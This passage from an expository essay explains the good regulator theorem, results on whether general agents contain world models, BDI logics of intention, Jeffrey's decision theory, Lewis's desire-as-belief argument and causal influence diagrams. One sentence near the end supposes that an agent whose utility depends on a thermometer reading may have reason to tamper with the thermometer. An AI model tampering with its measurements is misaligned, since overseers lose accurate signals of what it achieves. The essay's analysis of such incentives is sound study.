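where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcome becomes harder to predict. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates the theorem compactly. Among the regulators that achieve the lowest possible entropy, any that is as simple as possible must be a "homomorphic image" of the system. Roughly, this means that the state of the system fixes what the regulator does, although several states may call for the same action.

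Suppose half of days are cold and half are mild. A regulator that turns the heater on for cold days and off for mild ones keeps the room at 20 degrees, so the entropy of the room's temperature is zero. If the heater stays off all year, the room is at 20 degrees on half the days and 10 degrees on the rest, and the entropy is one bit. The successful regulator counts as a model because its two settings correspond to the two kinds of day.

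The theorem needs the simplicity condition. Suppose the heater also has an economy setting that has the same effect as "off" on mild days. A regulator that tosses a coin on mild days to choose between the two does its job perfectly, but the weather doesn't determine its action. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) therefore point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby proved only that *some* good regulators are models, namely those without unnecessary complexity, which is less than their title claims.

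Richens and colleagues question whether even these should be called models. In their reading, Conant and Ashby show that the regulator's policy is deterministic and then call the policy a model. But the policy may be constant. If a room stays at 20 degrees all year without any heating, the simplest optimal regulator does nothing, yet under the theorem it still counts as a model of the weather, even though it never responds to the weather.

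Even a regulator that responds to every change in the weather may be unable to predict anything. It matches an action to each state as it arises, and doesn't need to represent what any other action would have done. The theorem also has little to do with goals in the ordinary sense. A cooling unit that held the room at 5 degrees every day would achieve zero entropy too, whether or not anyone wanted a cold room.

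### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues keep Conant and Ashby's aim but change what counts as a model. In their version, the agent may sense only part of its environment. Its internal state determines its action and changes when sensor readings arrive. An observer chooses which conditions count as good, and the agent is a good regulator if there are starting points from which conditions stay good indefinitely. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

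For example, suppose a simple thermostat controls the heater in a room that warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on when the temperature falls to 20 degrees and off when it reaches 23. Once this cycle is under way, the temperature at the start of any minute is 20, 21 or 22 if the heater is on, and 21, 22 or 23 if it is off. We can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is 20, 21 or 22, and "off" as the belief that it is 21, 22 or 23.

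These beliefs change as they should. A reasoner who believed the temperature was 20, 21 or 22, and then heated the room for a minute, would expect 21, 22 or 23. If the sensor does not report 23, only 21 and 22 are left. The thermostat stays on, and in that state it "believes" both temperatures are possible. If the sensor reports 23, the thermostat switches off, and 23 is among the temperatures it "believes" possible when off. The thermostat forgets some information, since it could have ruled out 20 after a minute of heating, but Virgo and colleagues allow this.

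In general, they take a set R of combinations of agent state and environment state. Every combination in R must be good, and must lead to another combination in R. They then define

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) ∈ R }

so the belief attributed to an agent in state x is that the environment is in one of the states y that R pairs with x. Their proof shows that these beliefs update consistently exactly when R never leads outside itself. The theorem therefore applies to every good regulator, without Conant and Ashby's condition about simplicity.

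The result also applies to doorstops. A doorstop has only one state, so its single belief, that the door is in an acceptable position, never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such models trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective whose beliefs narrow as evidence comes in. They also reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that designing a good regulator must begin with building a model.

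On this theory, which model an agent has depends partly on the observer. An observer can interpret an agent that works in several environments as having a model of any of them, so our thermostat has as many possible models as there are rooms it could control. The observer also chooses which conditions count as good, and therefore what the goal is. The theorem thus doesn't settle whether a goal inside the agent needs a world-model, since it applies even if the only goal is in the observer's description.

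### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues demand more of the agent and get a stronger result. Their theorem, introduced earlier, concerns decision-making machinery that takes the goal as an input anyone can change. Benson-Tilsen had imagined a similar arrangement in *Control* (2022), in which an agent's utility function is removed and a different one inserted. The agent would retain its decision-making machinery but pursue different outcomes.

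The environment has a finite number of states, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The probability that an action will produce a given result in a given state never changes. The agent observes the state fully, has at least two actions, and does not choose at random. Each goal is a list of results to achieve in order, or a choice between such lists. Each result must be achieved now, at the next step or eventually. The length of the longest list is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to some depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. A perfect agent has δ = 0, and an agent with δ = 0.5 may succeed only half as often as a perfect one.

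Suppose a robot of this kind knows about a sticky door that swings shut after every push, and we want to find p, the probability that a push opens it. We offer the robot two bets on the next ten pushes. It takes the low bet by first turning left, and wins if the door opens at most k times. It takes the high bet by first turning right, and wins if the door opens more than k times. It must make all ten pushes either way, so its only decision is which bet to take, and its first turn shows which one it chose.

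If p is 0.7, the chances are as follows.

| k | Low bet wins | High bet wins | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

As we raise k, a perfect robot switches from right to left at k = 7, so we estimate p as 7/10. Ten pushes give only a rough estimate, because a robot that knew a door opened 72% of the time would switch at the same point. Bets on more pushes give a more precise one, since the switching point stays close to the median number of openings, which is about p times the number of pushes. We don't have to look inside the robot, or even let it reach the door. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a complete model of how the environment changes.

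### Competence, depth and immediate goals

A less competent robot gives a vaguer answer. With δ = 0.5 it may take the worse bet whenever that bet has at least half the better one's chance of winning. In the table this allows either choice at k = 6 and k = 7. The robot might therefore first turn left at 6, 7 or 8, and our estimate of p could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove the general bound

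|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where p̂ is the estimate and n is the depth of the goals. A bet on ten pushes has depth 21, because it consists of the first turn and then two steps for each push. For our door and a robot with δ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.20. With a hundred pushes, at depth 201, it falls to 0.065. Even an agent that fails often must therefore encode an accurate model if it keeps the same relative success rate on sufficiently long goals.

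The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the door opened only once in a hundred pushes, the bound at depth 201 would be 0.014. That is larger than the 0.01 probability itself, so a robot could be this competent and still treat the door as permanently shut.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because a robot that chose its bet by tossing a coin would win half the time whatever the door was like. No strategy's chance of winning can exceed 1, so the robot would always have at least half the best possible chance, yet we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. Cifuentes also extends the result to environments that the agent can observe only in part.

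Agents that pursue only immediate goals do not need a world-model. To have the best chance of a warm room at the next step, an agent needs to know only whether "on" or "off" is more likely to produce one. It chooses "on" whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues' proof uses a more extreme environment, in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. The bets on the door reveal more because varying k makes the robot compare the door's behaviour with a known standard. When actions have different effects, an agent with immediate goals still needs to rank them correctly for each goal. That ranking is information about the world, but it is not enough to predict what will happen.

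Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then estimated the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices among goals. With goals of depth up to 600, the average error was 0.155 for the agents with the least training and 0.031 for those with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents had learned explicit models and planned with them, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model an agent already has, not whether an agent built without one would acquire it.

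*Robust agents learn causal world models* instead keeps the agent's objective fixed and changes its surroundings. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision and must choose well after any of a large set of interventions on its environment. They prove that in almost all such problems, a perfect agent's choices reveal the causal diagram and probabilities for everything that affects its utility, and a nearly perfect agent's choices reveal them approximately. Their proof mixes interventions in different proportions and finds the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision, much as we varied k. The proof covers tasks where the decision doesn't change the environment, such as classification, and excludes tasks such as heating a room.

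Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed surroundings can require more knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent might predict air pressure and barometer readings perfectly without knowing which causes the other. It could use those predictions to plan well until someone tampered with the barometer.

### Control without prediction

A thermostat meets several of Benson-Tilsen's requirements for a telopheme. The dial is small, and turning it from 18 to 21 degrees predictably changes the room's temperature. If a set temperature counts as a goal representation, it is an operative one, although the thermostat predicts nothing.

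In *Control*, Benson-Tilsen says that simple feedback systems have targets but not goals, because he reserves "goal" for systems with some breadth in what they can control. A commenter on the essay instead treats the thermostat as a central case of control, because it senses temperature and acts to keep it near a reference value despite disturbances. An avalanche that destroys a village doesn't do this, because it would not have changed course to hit the village if the village had been just outside its path.

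Whether the word "goal" applies to the thermostat matters less than how the thermostat behaves when circumstances change. If an electrician reverses the wiring, so that the signal for heating now starts a cooler, the thermostat will go on cooling an already cold room, and no one can tell it about the wiring. It worked before because whoever installed it knew that heating warms a room and connected the wires accordingly. The wiring relied on that fact, but the thermostat has no representation of it to revise.

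Richens and colleagues trace the broader case against world-models to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) proposed that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can come from repeated perception and action without explicit representations. The idea is attractive because a memory can go out of date. Someone crossing a crowded room, for example, does better to keep looking than to memorise where everyone was standing.

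But an agent can observe only what is already the case. Our robot must turn left or right before it has pushed the door, and it can't tell by looking at the closed door how often it will open. If the robot could practise first, it could start with no knowledge and still learn to choose well. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to learn as they go where nobody can model the environment in advance. They expect models to matter most in tasks that allow no repeated attempts, for example because failure could be fatal.

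Brooks's approach is therefore most plausible where feedback is quick and mistakes do little harm. The theorem challenges his claim about *all* intelligent behaviour, because no amount of observation would help with a commitment of this kind. It does not fully contradict him, though, since he objected to explicit representations and the theorem shows only that information about the environment must be implicit in the agent's choices.

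Many learned policies fit Brooks's picture. In model-free reinforcement learning, training strengthens actions that lead to reward but doesn't build a separate model for planning. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such agents now handle a wide range of tasks, which had seemed to vindicate Brooks. Their theorem assumes nothing about how an agent was built or trained, so it also applies to these agents if they are competent at enough goals. It doesn't apply to a habit that serves only one goal. Some model-free networks may also have learned to plan internally, but only experiments on the networks can show whether they have.

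### A model that the agent consults

Imagine two robots that always make the same bets about the door. One stores the number 0.7 and uses it to calculate the chances of each bet. The other looks up the correct first turn in a huge table that covers every possible bet. Richens and colleagues' procedure would recover 0.7 from both. Yet the robot with the table never predicts anything, so it has no world-model in the sense used here. It still pursues whatever goal we give it, and adjusts its behaviour when we change the goal. Evidently, a wide range of goals can direct an agent's behaviour without the agent consulting a model.

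The table still contains real information about the door, whereas the doorstop's beliefs exist only in an observer's interpretation. Some results in decision theory allow similarly generous interpretations. Leonard Savage's theorem, for example, identifies beliefs and utilities for any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms. Richens and colleagues object that this does not show whether the agent has learned how its environment works. One might assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. Their own procedure would not recover 0.7 from a robot that turned left or right at random.

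The procedure can also recover a false model. Suppose the calculating robot stores 0.4 by mistake and makes the best bets it can given that number. It will switch to the low bet at k = 4, and we will estimate p as 0.4. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem holds for this case if competence means doing well according to the agent's own model. But the existence of that model is a premise of this version, so it cannot show that agents need one.

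To find out whether an agent consults a model, we have to change the model and see what the agent does. If we replace the calculating robot's 0.7 with 0.95, it will revise all its bets to suit a door that opens more easily. Changing one entry in the table changes only one bet, so fitting the robot to the better door means rewriting entries throughout. Richens and colleagues warn that a test of this kind can be circular, because an agent that adapts correctly to such interventions must already have a causal model. The warning applies if researchers assume that the agent will adapt, but if they make the change and observe that it does, its behaviour is evidence that it has a model.

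Memory limits are a practical reason to doubt that capable agents rely on tables. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so a table with an entry for each would soon be too large for any memory. The agent has to compress the information, and it can do so very efficiently by storing the environment's probabilities and calculating from them.

A third robot could use a stored 0.7 without calculating the chance of winning any bet. It would multiply 0.7 by the number of pushes, round to the nearest whole number, and turn left if k is at least that large. This rule would get nearly all the bets right. Replacing the 0.7 would change the robot's bets, just as it does for the calculating robot. So the third robot uses a stored fact about the door, even though it never predicts how a bet will turn out.

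## Formal rules that tie goals to beliefs

A person can reasonably wish for something she believes will never happen, but if she intends to catch the 8.15 and believes she will miss it, her attitudes conflict. Philosophers and logicians have proposed rules for which combinations of goals and beliefs a rational agent may have. Most of these rules require only consistency, so an agent could follow them without ever acting.

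### Intending without believing

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans. People rarely have time to work out the best action when they have to act, and they need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves, so they settle some questions in advance. On Bratman's account, a desire may influence what someone does, but an intention controls it, resists reconsideration and shapes further planning. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) gives the example of a lecturer who intends to drive to Amsterdam tomorrow and so no longer has reason to look up trains.

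A plan can guide an agent only if it fits what she believes. Bratman requires that, other things being equal, it be possible for the agent to do everything she intends if her beliefs are true. Someone who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home, but believes that she will not stop, violates this requirement. She can't sensibly plan the rest of her evening, because her intention gives her a reason to count on having the book and her belief gives her a reason not to.

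Bratman argues that it is irrational to intend something while believing you will not do it, but that it need not be irrational to intend it without believing you will. He calls this the *asymmetry thesis*. For example, he imagines intending to stop at a shop while knowing that he is absent-minded and may cycle straight past it, and he thinks this intention can still be rational.

Donald Davidson had already described a similar case in *Intending* (1978). A man writes heavily on a stack of carbon paper, trying to make ten legible copies. He doubts he is succeeding, since the pressure may not reach the bottom sheet. But if all ten copies turn out legible, he has made them intentionally. So someone can do something intentionally without believing he is doing it.

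Paul Grice and Gilbert Harman held that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. They could say that the man making carbon copies intends only to press hard and hopes for ten copies. But "hopes" seems too weak if he starts a fresh stack whenever the tenth copy is too faint to read, and stops once it is legible.

Bratman's requirement has to allow for beliefs that depend on the agent's own decisions. Suppose Ben believes he will be at home this evening, as he usually is. Going to the cinema conflicts with that belief, but he will stop believing it if he decides to go, so the option is still open to him. If he believes the cinema has closed down, however, no decision of his will change that belief, so he should not plan to see a film there.

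### Choosing among the futures one believes possible

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned much of Bratman's theory into a logic. They used *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things could go. Each world here is a single timeline. Let B be the set of timelines compatible with what the agent believes, and let C be the timelines it chooses, of which there must be at least one. The agent believes p if p is true in every timeline in B, and has p as a goal if p is true in every timeline in C. A rule called *realism* connects the two sets:

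C ⊆ B

This means that every timeline the agent chooses must be one it believes possible.

Realism reproduces the asymmetry thesis. If the copier thinks the tenth copy may or may not be legible, B contains both successes and failures. C can leave out the failures, so ten legible copies can be his goal even though he does not believe he will make them. If he were sure the tenth copy would be illegible, B would contain no success for him to choose.

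But realism also makes a goal of everything the agent considers inevitable. Whatever is true throughout B is true throughout C, so

BEL(p) → GOAL(p)

and an agent that believes the sun will rise tomorrow has tomorrow's sunrise as a goal. Meyer and colleagues call this principle somewhat counterintuitive. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, use the word "choice" instead of "goal", which makes it easier to accept. An agent that chooses a future has to take everything in it, including the sunrise.

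Cohen and Levesque define intention in stages. An agent has an *achievement goal* if it believes that p is false now, and p becomes true later in every timeline it chooses. The goal is *persistent* if the agent will not drop it until it believes that p is true or never will be. An intention is, roughly, a persistent goal of having acted to bring p about, after believing that one was about to do so. The copier might produce ten legible copies and still not fulfil such an intention, because he never believed that he was about to produce them.

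### Whether the patient wants the pain

For example, a patient may intend to have a tooth filled and believe that fillings always hurt. Of three futures, a painful filling, a painless filling and no filling, she believes that only the first and third are possible. She chooses a future with a filling, so realism restricts her to the painful one. Pain is then true throughout C, so the logic counts it as one of her goals, and even as an achievement goal, since she is not in pain yet.

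This is the *side-effect problem*. People foresee many results of their actions that they don't intend, and a theory of intention should distinguish these from the results they do intend. Behaviour usually shows which are which. If the dentist cancels, the patient will look for another dentist, but if the drilling turns out not to hurt, she won't look for some other way to be hurt.

Cohen and Levesque claim that in their theory agents need not intend all the side effects they foresee, and the definition of persistence explains why. Suppose the patient hears about a new anaesthetic and begins to think the filling might not hurt. She now believes that futures with a painless filling are possible, and she can choose them. She has dropped the goal of pain without believing either that the pain has happened or that it never will, so the goal was not persistent and she never intended the pain.

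The reply works only if the patient stops believing that fillings hurt. Rao and Georgeff object that if she keeps believing it, the pain remains among her goals for as long as the filling does. Cohen and Levesque's definition of persistence also depends on the agent's actual future. If two patients have exactly the same beliefs and plans today, but only one will ever hear about the anaesthetic, the other has a persistent goal of being in pain. It would be more natural to ask whether each patient *would* drop that goal if her belief changed, but a single timeline includes only what does happen.

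### Branching futures

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, offer a different solution. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) They follow Bratman in treating intention as a basic attitude, whereas Cohen and Levesque had defined it in terms of other attitudes. Each of their possible worlds is a tree. The agent may believe several trees possible because it is unsure of the facts. The branches of each tree represent what the agent could do and how its attempts could turn out. Pruning a tree's branches leaves a smaller tree with fewer options.

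Their rule is called *strong realism*, though Meyer and colleagues confusingly use that name for Cohen and Levesque's rule. For every tree that the agent believes possible, one of its goal trees must be either that whole tree or a pruned version of it. Every goal tree must contain an intention tree in the same way.

The agent may also have goal trees that match nothing it believes possible. The dental patient can have one in which the filling doesn't hurt. All her goal trees then include the filling, but not all of them include pain, so pain is not a goal, however firmly and permanently she believes that fillings hurt. She can still use that belief when she plans, for instance by bringing a strong painkiller.

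The extra tree in the patient's goals represents a scenario she considers impossible. It shows that what she wants would be just as complete without the pain, and it does not predict what will happen. The device does not help with logical consequences, since Rao and Georgeff accept that an agent in their system intends every logical truth, including that the moon either is or is not made of cheese.

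Strong realism is also stricter about doubt than it looks. Suppose the copier is unsure whether the paper is too thick for ten copies. Then in one of the trees he believes possible, the paper is too thick and no branch leads to ten legible copies. Pruning cannot add one, so he cannot have ten copies as a goal. If he is sure the paper is thin enough and doubts only whether he will press hard enough, every tree has a successful branch and the goal is allowed. Bratman's requirement does not distinguish these two kinds of doubt, and it is hard to see why it should.

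Sadek proposed a third rule, *weak realism*, which Meyer and colleagues describe. It requires only that the agent believe at least one of its chosen futures is possible. The patient can choose both a future with a painful filling and one with a painless filling, so the filling is a goal but the pain is not.

| Rule | Is pain one of the patient's goals? | Can the copier aim at ten copies if the paper may be too thick? |
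|---|---|---|
| Realism: all chosen timelines are believed possible | Yes | Yes |
| Weak realism: at least one chosen timeline is believed possible | No | Yes |
| Strong realism: every believed tree contains a goal tree | No | No |

All three rules forbid goals that the agent is certain it cannot achieve. The patient who thinks every filling hurts cannot have a painless filling as a goal, though she may well wish for one. Rao and Georgeff would count that wish among her desires, which need not be achievable or even consistent with one another.

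In a second paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991), Rao and Georgeff compare their approach with Cohen and Levesque's. They conclude that Cohen and Levesque capture some aspects of the asymmetry thesis faithfully but leave some side-effect problems unsolved, while their own logic solves those problems but captures only a weak form of the thesis. A tree of possible futures shows which branches are open to the agent but not which one it expects to follow. The logic can therefore rule out intending what one believes impossible, but it has trouble with the cyclist who could stop at the bookshop but believes that he won't. The paper then combines the two approaches.

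### Value and probability in Savage and Jeffrey

Decision theory uses probabilities instead of all-or-nothing belief, so it can handle the copier's doubts. If pressing hard gives him a 40% chance of ten legible copies and pressing lightly gives him 5%, he should press hard unless the extra effort outweighs the better chance of success. The theory also doesn't depend on whether the dental patient aims at the pain, because she compares a painful filling, taken as a whole, with a neglected tooth.

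In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage separates *states* of the world, which the agent does not control, from *outcomes*. An act produces an outcome in each state. The agent assigns probabilities to states and utilities to outcomes, so learning which state is actual does not change the utility of any outcome.

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) abandons this division. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and each can have both a probability and a desirability. In a simple version of the theory,

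V(A) = Σ_w P(w | A) × V(w)

where w runs over the fully specified ways in which A could be true. The desirability of A is thus an average of their values, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true. Applied to acts, this is the rule of evidential decision theory.

Suppose a woman holds a raffle ticket with a 1% chance of the first prize, worth 100 to her, and a 9% chance of a small prize, worth 10. Losing is worth nothing. The desirability of winning something is

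V(win) = (0.01 × 100 + 0.09 × 10) / 0.10 = 19

If she learns that someone else has taken the first prize, V(win) falls to 10. She cares about the first prize as much as before, but "winning" now means winning the small prize. In Savage's theory the utilities of 100 and 10 stay fixed, and only the probabilities change.

Low probability alone does not make winning less desirable. If both chances were a hundred times smaller, V(win) would still be 19. But if she were sure of the small prize, V(win) and the value of her situation as a whole would both be 10, so hearing that she had won would not be good news. In Jeffrey's theory, something already certain is never better than the status quo, whereas Cohen and Levesque's realism makes it a goal.

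Now suppose the draw is over and she is certain that she has lost. The probability of winning is zero, and the formula gives

V(win) = 0 / 0

which is undefined. Yet she may still wish that she had won, and wish for the first prize more than for the small one. Jeffrey's theory does not represent either wish. One repair takes conditional probabilities as basic, so that P(first prize | win) can remain 0.1 even when P(win) is zero. The desirability of winning then stays at 19. This helps with wishes about how things might have turned out, including a mourner's wish that a friend had lived. It doesn't help someone who wants pi to be a rational number, because there is no coherent way for that to be true and so nothing to average.

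In Savage's theory the first prize keeps its utility of 100 after the draw, but that utility is now multiplied by a probability of zero, so changing it to 1,000 would not alter any choice she faces. This describes a wish well, since she still values the outcome but nothing she does depends on it. But Savage derives utilities from preferences among acts, including imaginary acts that produce the same outcome in every state. To give immortality a utility by this method, we have to ask how someone would choose if an act could guarantee it.

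### Could a desire be a belief about what is good?

Savage and Jeffrey both treat value and probability as separate quantities, although in Jeffrey's theory one can affect the other. Some philosophers would drop the separation. They think that wanting something is just believing that it is good, and that this belief can move a person to act without any further desire.

David Lewis attacked this idea in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and in a sequel in 1996. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he considered the thesis that a rational person is motivated to make something true to the extent that she believes it good. If we set the value of a good result at 1 and of any other at 0, the thesis becomes

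V(A) = P(A is good)

and it must hold whatever the person learns. Lewis showed that it cannot, given Jeffrey's definition of V and the usual way of revising probabilities.

Suppose a resident is unsure whether the council will build a bridge and whether building it would be good. Her probabilities are these.

| | Council builds it | Council does not |
|---|---|---|
| Building it would be good | 0.3 | 0.3 |
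| Building it would not be good | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The probability that the bridge would be good is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Its desirability is the probability that it is good if the council builds it, which is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The two values are equal, so the equation holds so far.

A friend who has seen both the engineers' report and the council's decision now tells her only that the bridge is not both a bad idea and dropped by the council. This removes the bottom right cell, and she divides the other three by 0.8 so that they add up to 1. The probability that the bridge would be good rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. But the news doesn't change the relative probabilities of the futures in which the council builds the bridge, so the bridge's desirability is still 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. She is more confident that the bridge would be good, but she doesn't want it any more than before.

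The problem does not depend on the particular numbers in the example. Learning that A is true never changes V(A), because V(A) is already an average over the cases where A is true. If the thesis holds before and after she learns A, then learning A cannot change the probability that A is good. A and the proposition that A is good must therefore be probabilistically independent, but outside trivial cases some possible piece of news will make them dependent, as the friend's remark does here.

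Huw Price replied in 1989 that the thesis should use a conditional belief:

V(A) = P(A is good | A)

In the example, both sides are 0.6 before and after the news. The revised equation seems closer to what someone who equates desire with belief should have meant, since what matters is how good the bridge would be if it existed. Lewis answered, roughly, that the equation describes an agent that necessarily desires one thing, goodness, and values everything else as a sign of it. On that reading, the equation still relies on a desire. It also inherits Jeffrey's gap, because the conditional probability may be undefined if A has probability zero.

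The proof also relies on Jeffrey's way of averaging. Causal decision theory treats an act as an intervention, so the act's value can change when the agent learns that she will perform it. For example, news that Cheryl was going to eat the banana would make a potassium deficiency more likely and so lower the value of eating it. This possible change in value blocks the first step of the proof, but it does not show that desire is belief.

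Other replies reject part of Lewis's set-up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Broome among those who doubt that formal decision theory describes the right things to settle the matter. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire something is for it to *appear* good, and an appearance is not a belief. One line can still look longer than another to someone who knows they are equal, so there is no reason to expect an appearance of goodness to follow the rules for revising beliefs.

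Alex Gregory's *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* sets aside Lewis's objection and defends a related view, that to desire to do something is to believe that one has a reason to do it. Gregory argues that one state can be both a belief and a desire, even though a belief should fit the world and the world should fit a desire, because the two demands concern different propositions. A desire to visit the dentist, for example, should fit the facts about whether the person has a reason to go, and it can also move the person to go.

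The obvious counterexample is a smoker who knows she has excellent reasons to quit but keeps smoking. Gregory says she does want to quit but lacks the motivation. He compares desire with beer, which can make people drunk but doesn't always do so. This protects the theory, but it means that knowing someone's desires no longer tells us what will motivate them.

An artificial agent could use a belief about goodness as its goal representation. We could give the heater agent's world-model a variable for "good", let it learn which rooms are good, and have the planner choose the action most likely to produce a good room. If new evidence convinced the agent that cold rooms were good, it would turn the heater off. Lewis could accept all of this and point out that we also had to build a planner that ranks actions by that variable.

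### Consistent goals that do nothing

Bratman's requirement is a rule about what a planner ought not to combine, and people sometimes violate it. A traveller can run for a train, fully intending to catch it, while believing that she will miss it. She acts on her intention even though it conflicts with her belief. Consistency is also not enough to produce action. One of Strawson's Weather Watchers could rank every pattern of sun and rain in a way that satisfies Jeffrey's axioms and still never move.

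We can use the rule to maximise expected utility as a standard of rationality, to identify which choices to criticise, or as a description of how an agent works, as we did for the mechanism that operates the heater agent's switch.

Only one of the eight basic axioms in Rao and Georgeff's logic leads from an attitude to an act:

INTEND(does(e)) → does(e)

Under one axiom, if an agent intends to perform a simple action e now, it performs e. An unsuccessful attempt counts as performing e, because success also depends on the environment. The axiom allows the agent to take actions it never intended, and it does not apply until the agent has settled on a single action. Meyer and colleagues find it rather strict, since an agent might reasonably postpone an intended action.

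This axiom links intention to action without specifying how one produces the other. Even the version of Davidson's climber who decides to let go, and is so horrified by his decision that he loses his grip, would satisfy it, although his intention does not select the action.

The logician Munindar Singh found that, in Cohen and Levesque's theory, a goal could be fulfilled without any action. Creel and colleagues describe the theorem that leads to this result. Suppose a football fan has a persistent goal that his team win the league. The theory assumes that he will eventually drop this goal, and by definition he drops it only when he believes either that the team has won or that it never will. If he never comes to believe that it can't win, and is always right when he believes it has won, it follows that the team wins the league, even if he does nothing.

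Rao and Georgeff noticed the same weakness in their first theorems, which do not use the axiom connecting intention to action. They therefore proved another theorem about agents that perform only intended actions and whose beliefs about the results persist as they act. Creel and colleagues instead repair Cohen and Levesque's theory by assuming that agents do not procrastinate for ever. Unless events defeat it, a commitment must eventually become a stronger kind of intention, which includes a plan that the agent believes will achieve the goal now.

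Even with this repair, the formula for bringing p about requires only that the agent acts and that p is true afterwards. For example, a man who fills his kettle just before dawn can correctly believe that the sun will be up when he has finished. A single timeline cannot represent the fact that the sun would have risen anyway, whereas Rao and Georgeff's trees can at least include a branch on which he leaves the kettle empty and the sun still rises.

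## The causal path from action to outcome

Filling a kettle before dawn has no effect on the sunrise, so a causal diagram has no arrow from the kettle to the sun. With a few extra labels, such diagrams also help researchers work out which parts of the world an agent has reason to influence, and how a missing arrow affects its behaviour.

### The heater as a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* has three kinds of node. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, represent what the agent chooses. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, represent what the agent is trying to maximise. Chance nodes, drawn as circles, represent everything else that can vary; *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls them structure nodes. An arrow into a chance or utility node means direct causal influence, while an arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow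 comes from when it chooses.

The heater agent's diagram has one decision node (the switch), two chance nodes (the weather and the room), and one utility node (comfort), which is 1 if the room is warm and 0 if it is cold. Arrows run from the switch to the room, from the weather to the room, and from the room to comfort. No arrow runs from the weather to the switch, because the agent cannot see the weather.

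Now delete the arrow from the switch to the room, as if someone had cut the heater's cable. The room is warm only on mild days, which are one day in five, so

EU(on) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

EU(off) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

and the two actions tie. The agent values warmth as much as before, and its planner still looks for the action with the highest expected utility. Making warmth a thousand times more valuable would only raise both figures to 200. The agent's goal has become a wish, and any other consideration can now settle the choice. If we added a second utility node for the electricity bill, with an arrow from the switch, even a tiny cost would make the agent leave the heater off.

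This assumes that the agent knows about the cable. Otherwise it will keep switching on the heater, to no effect. Everitt and colleagues study agents that choose optimally, so in their analysis the arrows in the agent's model match the causal links in the world.

### When an agent has reason to control something

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if it could change its utility by influencing X. To test for this, we start from the agent's best policy and change X alone, giving it the value it would have had under some other decision d. There is an incentive if

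E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal policy. The heater agent's best action is to switch the heater on, which gives 0.9. If we leave the switch on but let the room be as it would have been with the switch off, expected utility falls to 0.2. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the room's temperature.

They prove that a diagram permits such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to a utility node:

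decision → … → X → … → utility

A causal path from action to outcome makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee one. Suppose an agent wants the room at 21 degrees, and the heater would raise it from 18 to 24. The causal path exists, but if the agent minds three degrees too hot exactly as much as three degrees too cold, it has no reason to prefer the heater on or off. Without a path, no choice of probabilities and utilities can create the incentive.

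The path has to start at the decision. The weather affects comfort, so the agent would benefit from setting it, but the switch does not affect the weather. An earlier version of the theory, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), required only a path from the variable to utility, so it counted the weather. Carey (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that this includes events the agent cannot feasibly bring about. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable like the weather, which the agent can only wish to change, has *value of control* but no control incentive.

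The path must also reach a utility node. If the heater dries the air and the agent doesn't care about humidity, the dry air is a side effect. Every optimal policy may produce dry air, but the agent has no incentive to produce it. The diagram separates the dental patient's filling from her pain without any rule about which futures she may choose. If the utility node depends on a thermometer reading instead of the room's temperature, the path runs through the thermometer, and the agent may have reason to tamper with it.

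The condition uses only the arrows, so it cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. It also covers only a single decision by a single agent. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) is an attempt to remove this second limit by extending the diagrams to several agents.

### Whether the agent would adapt

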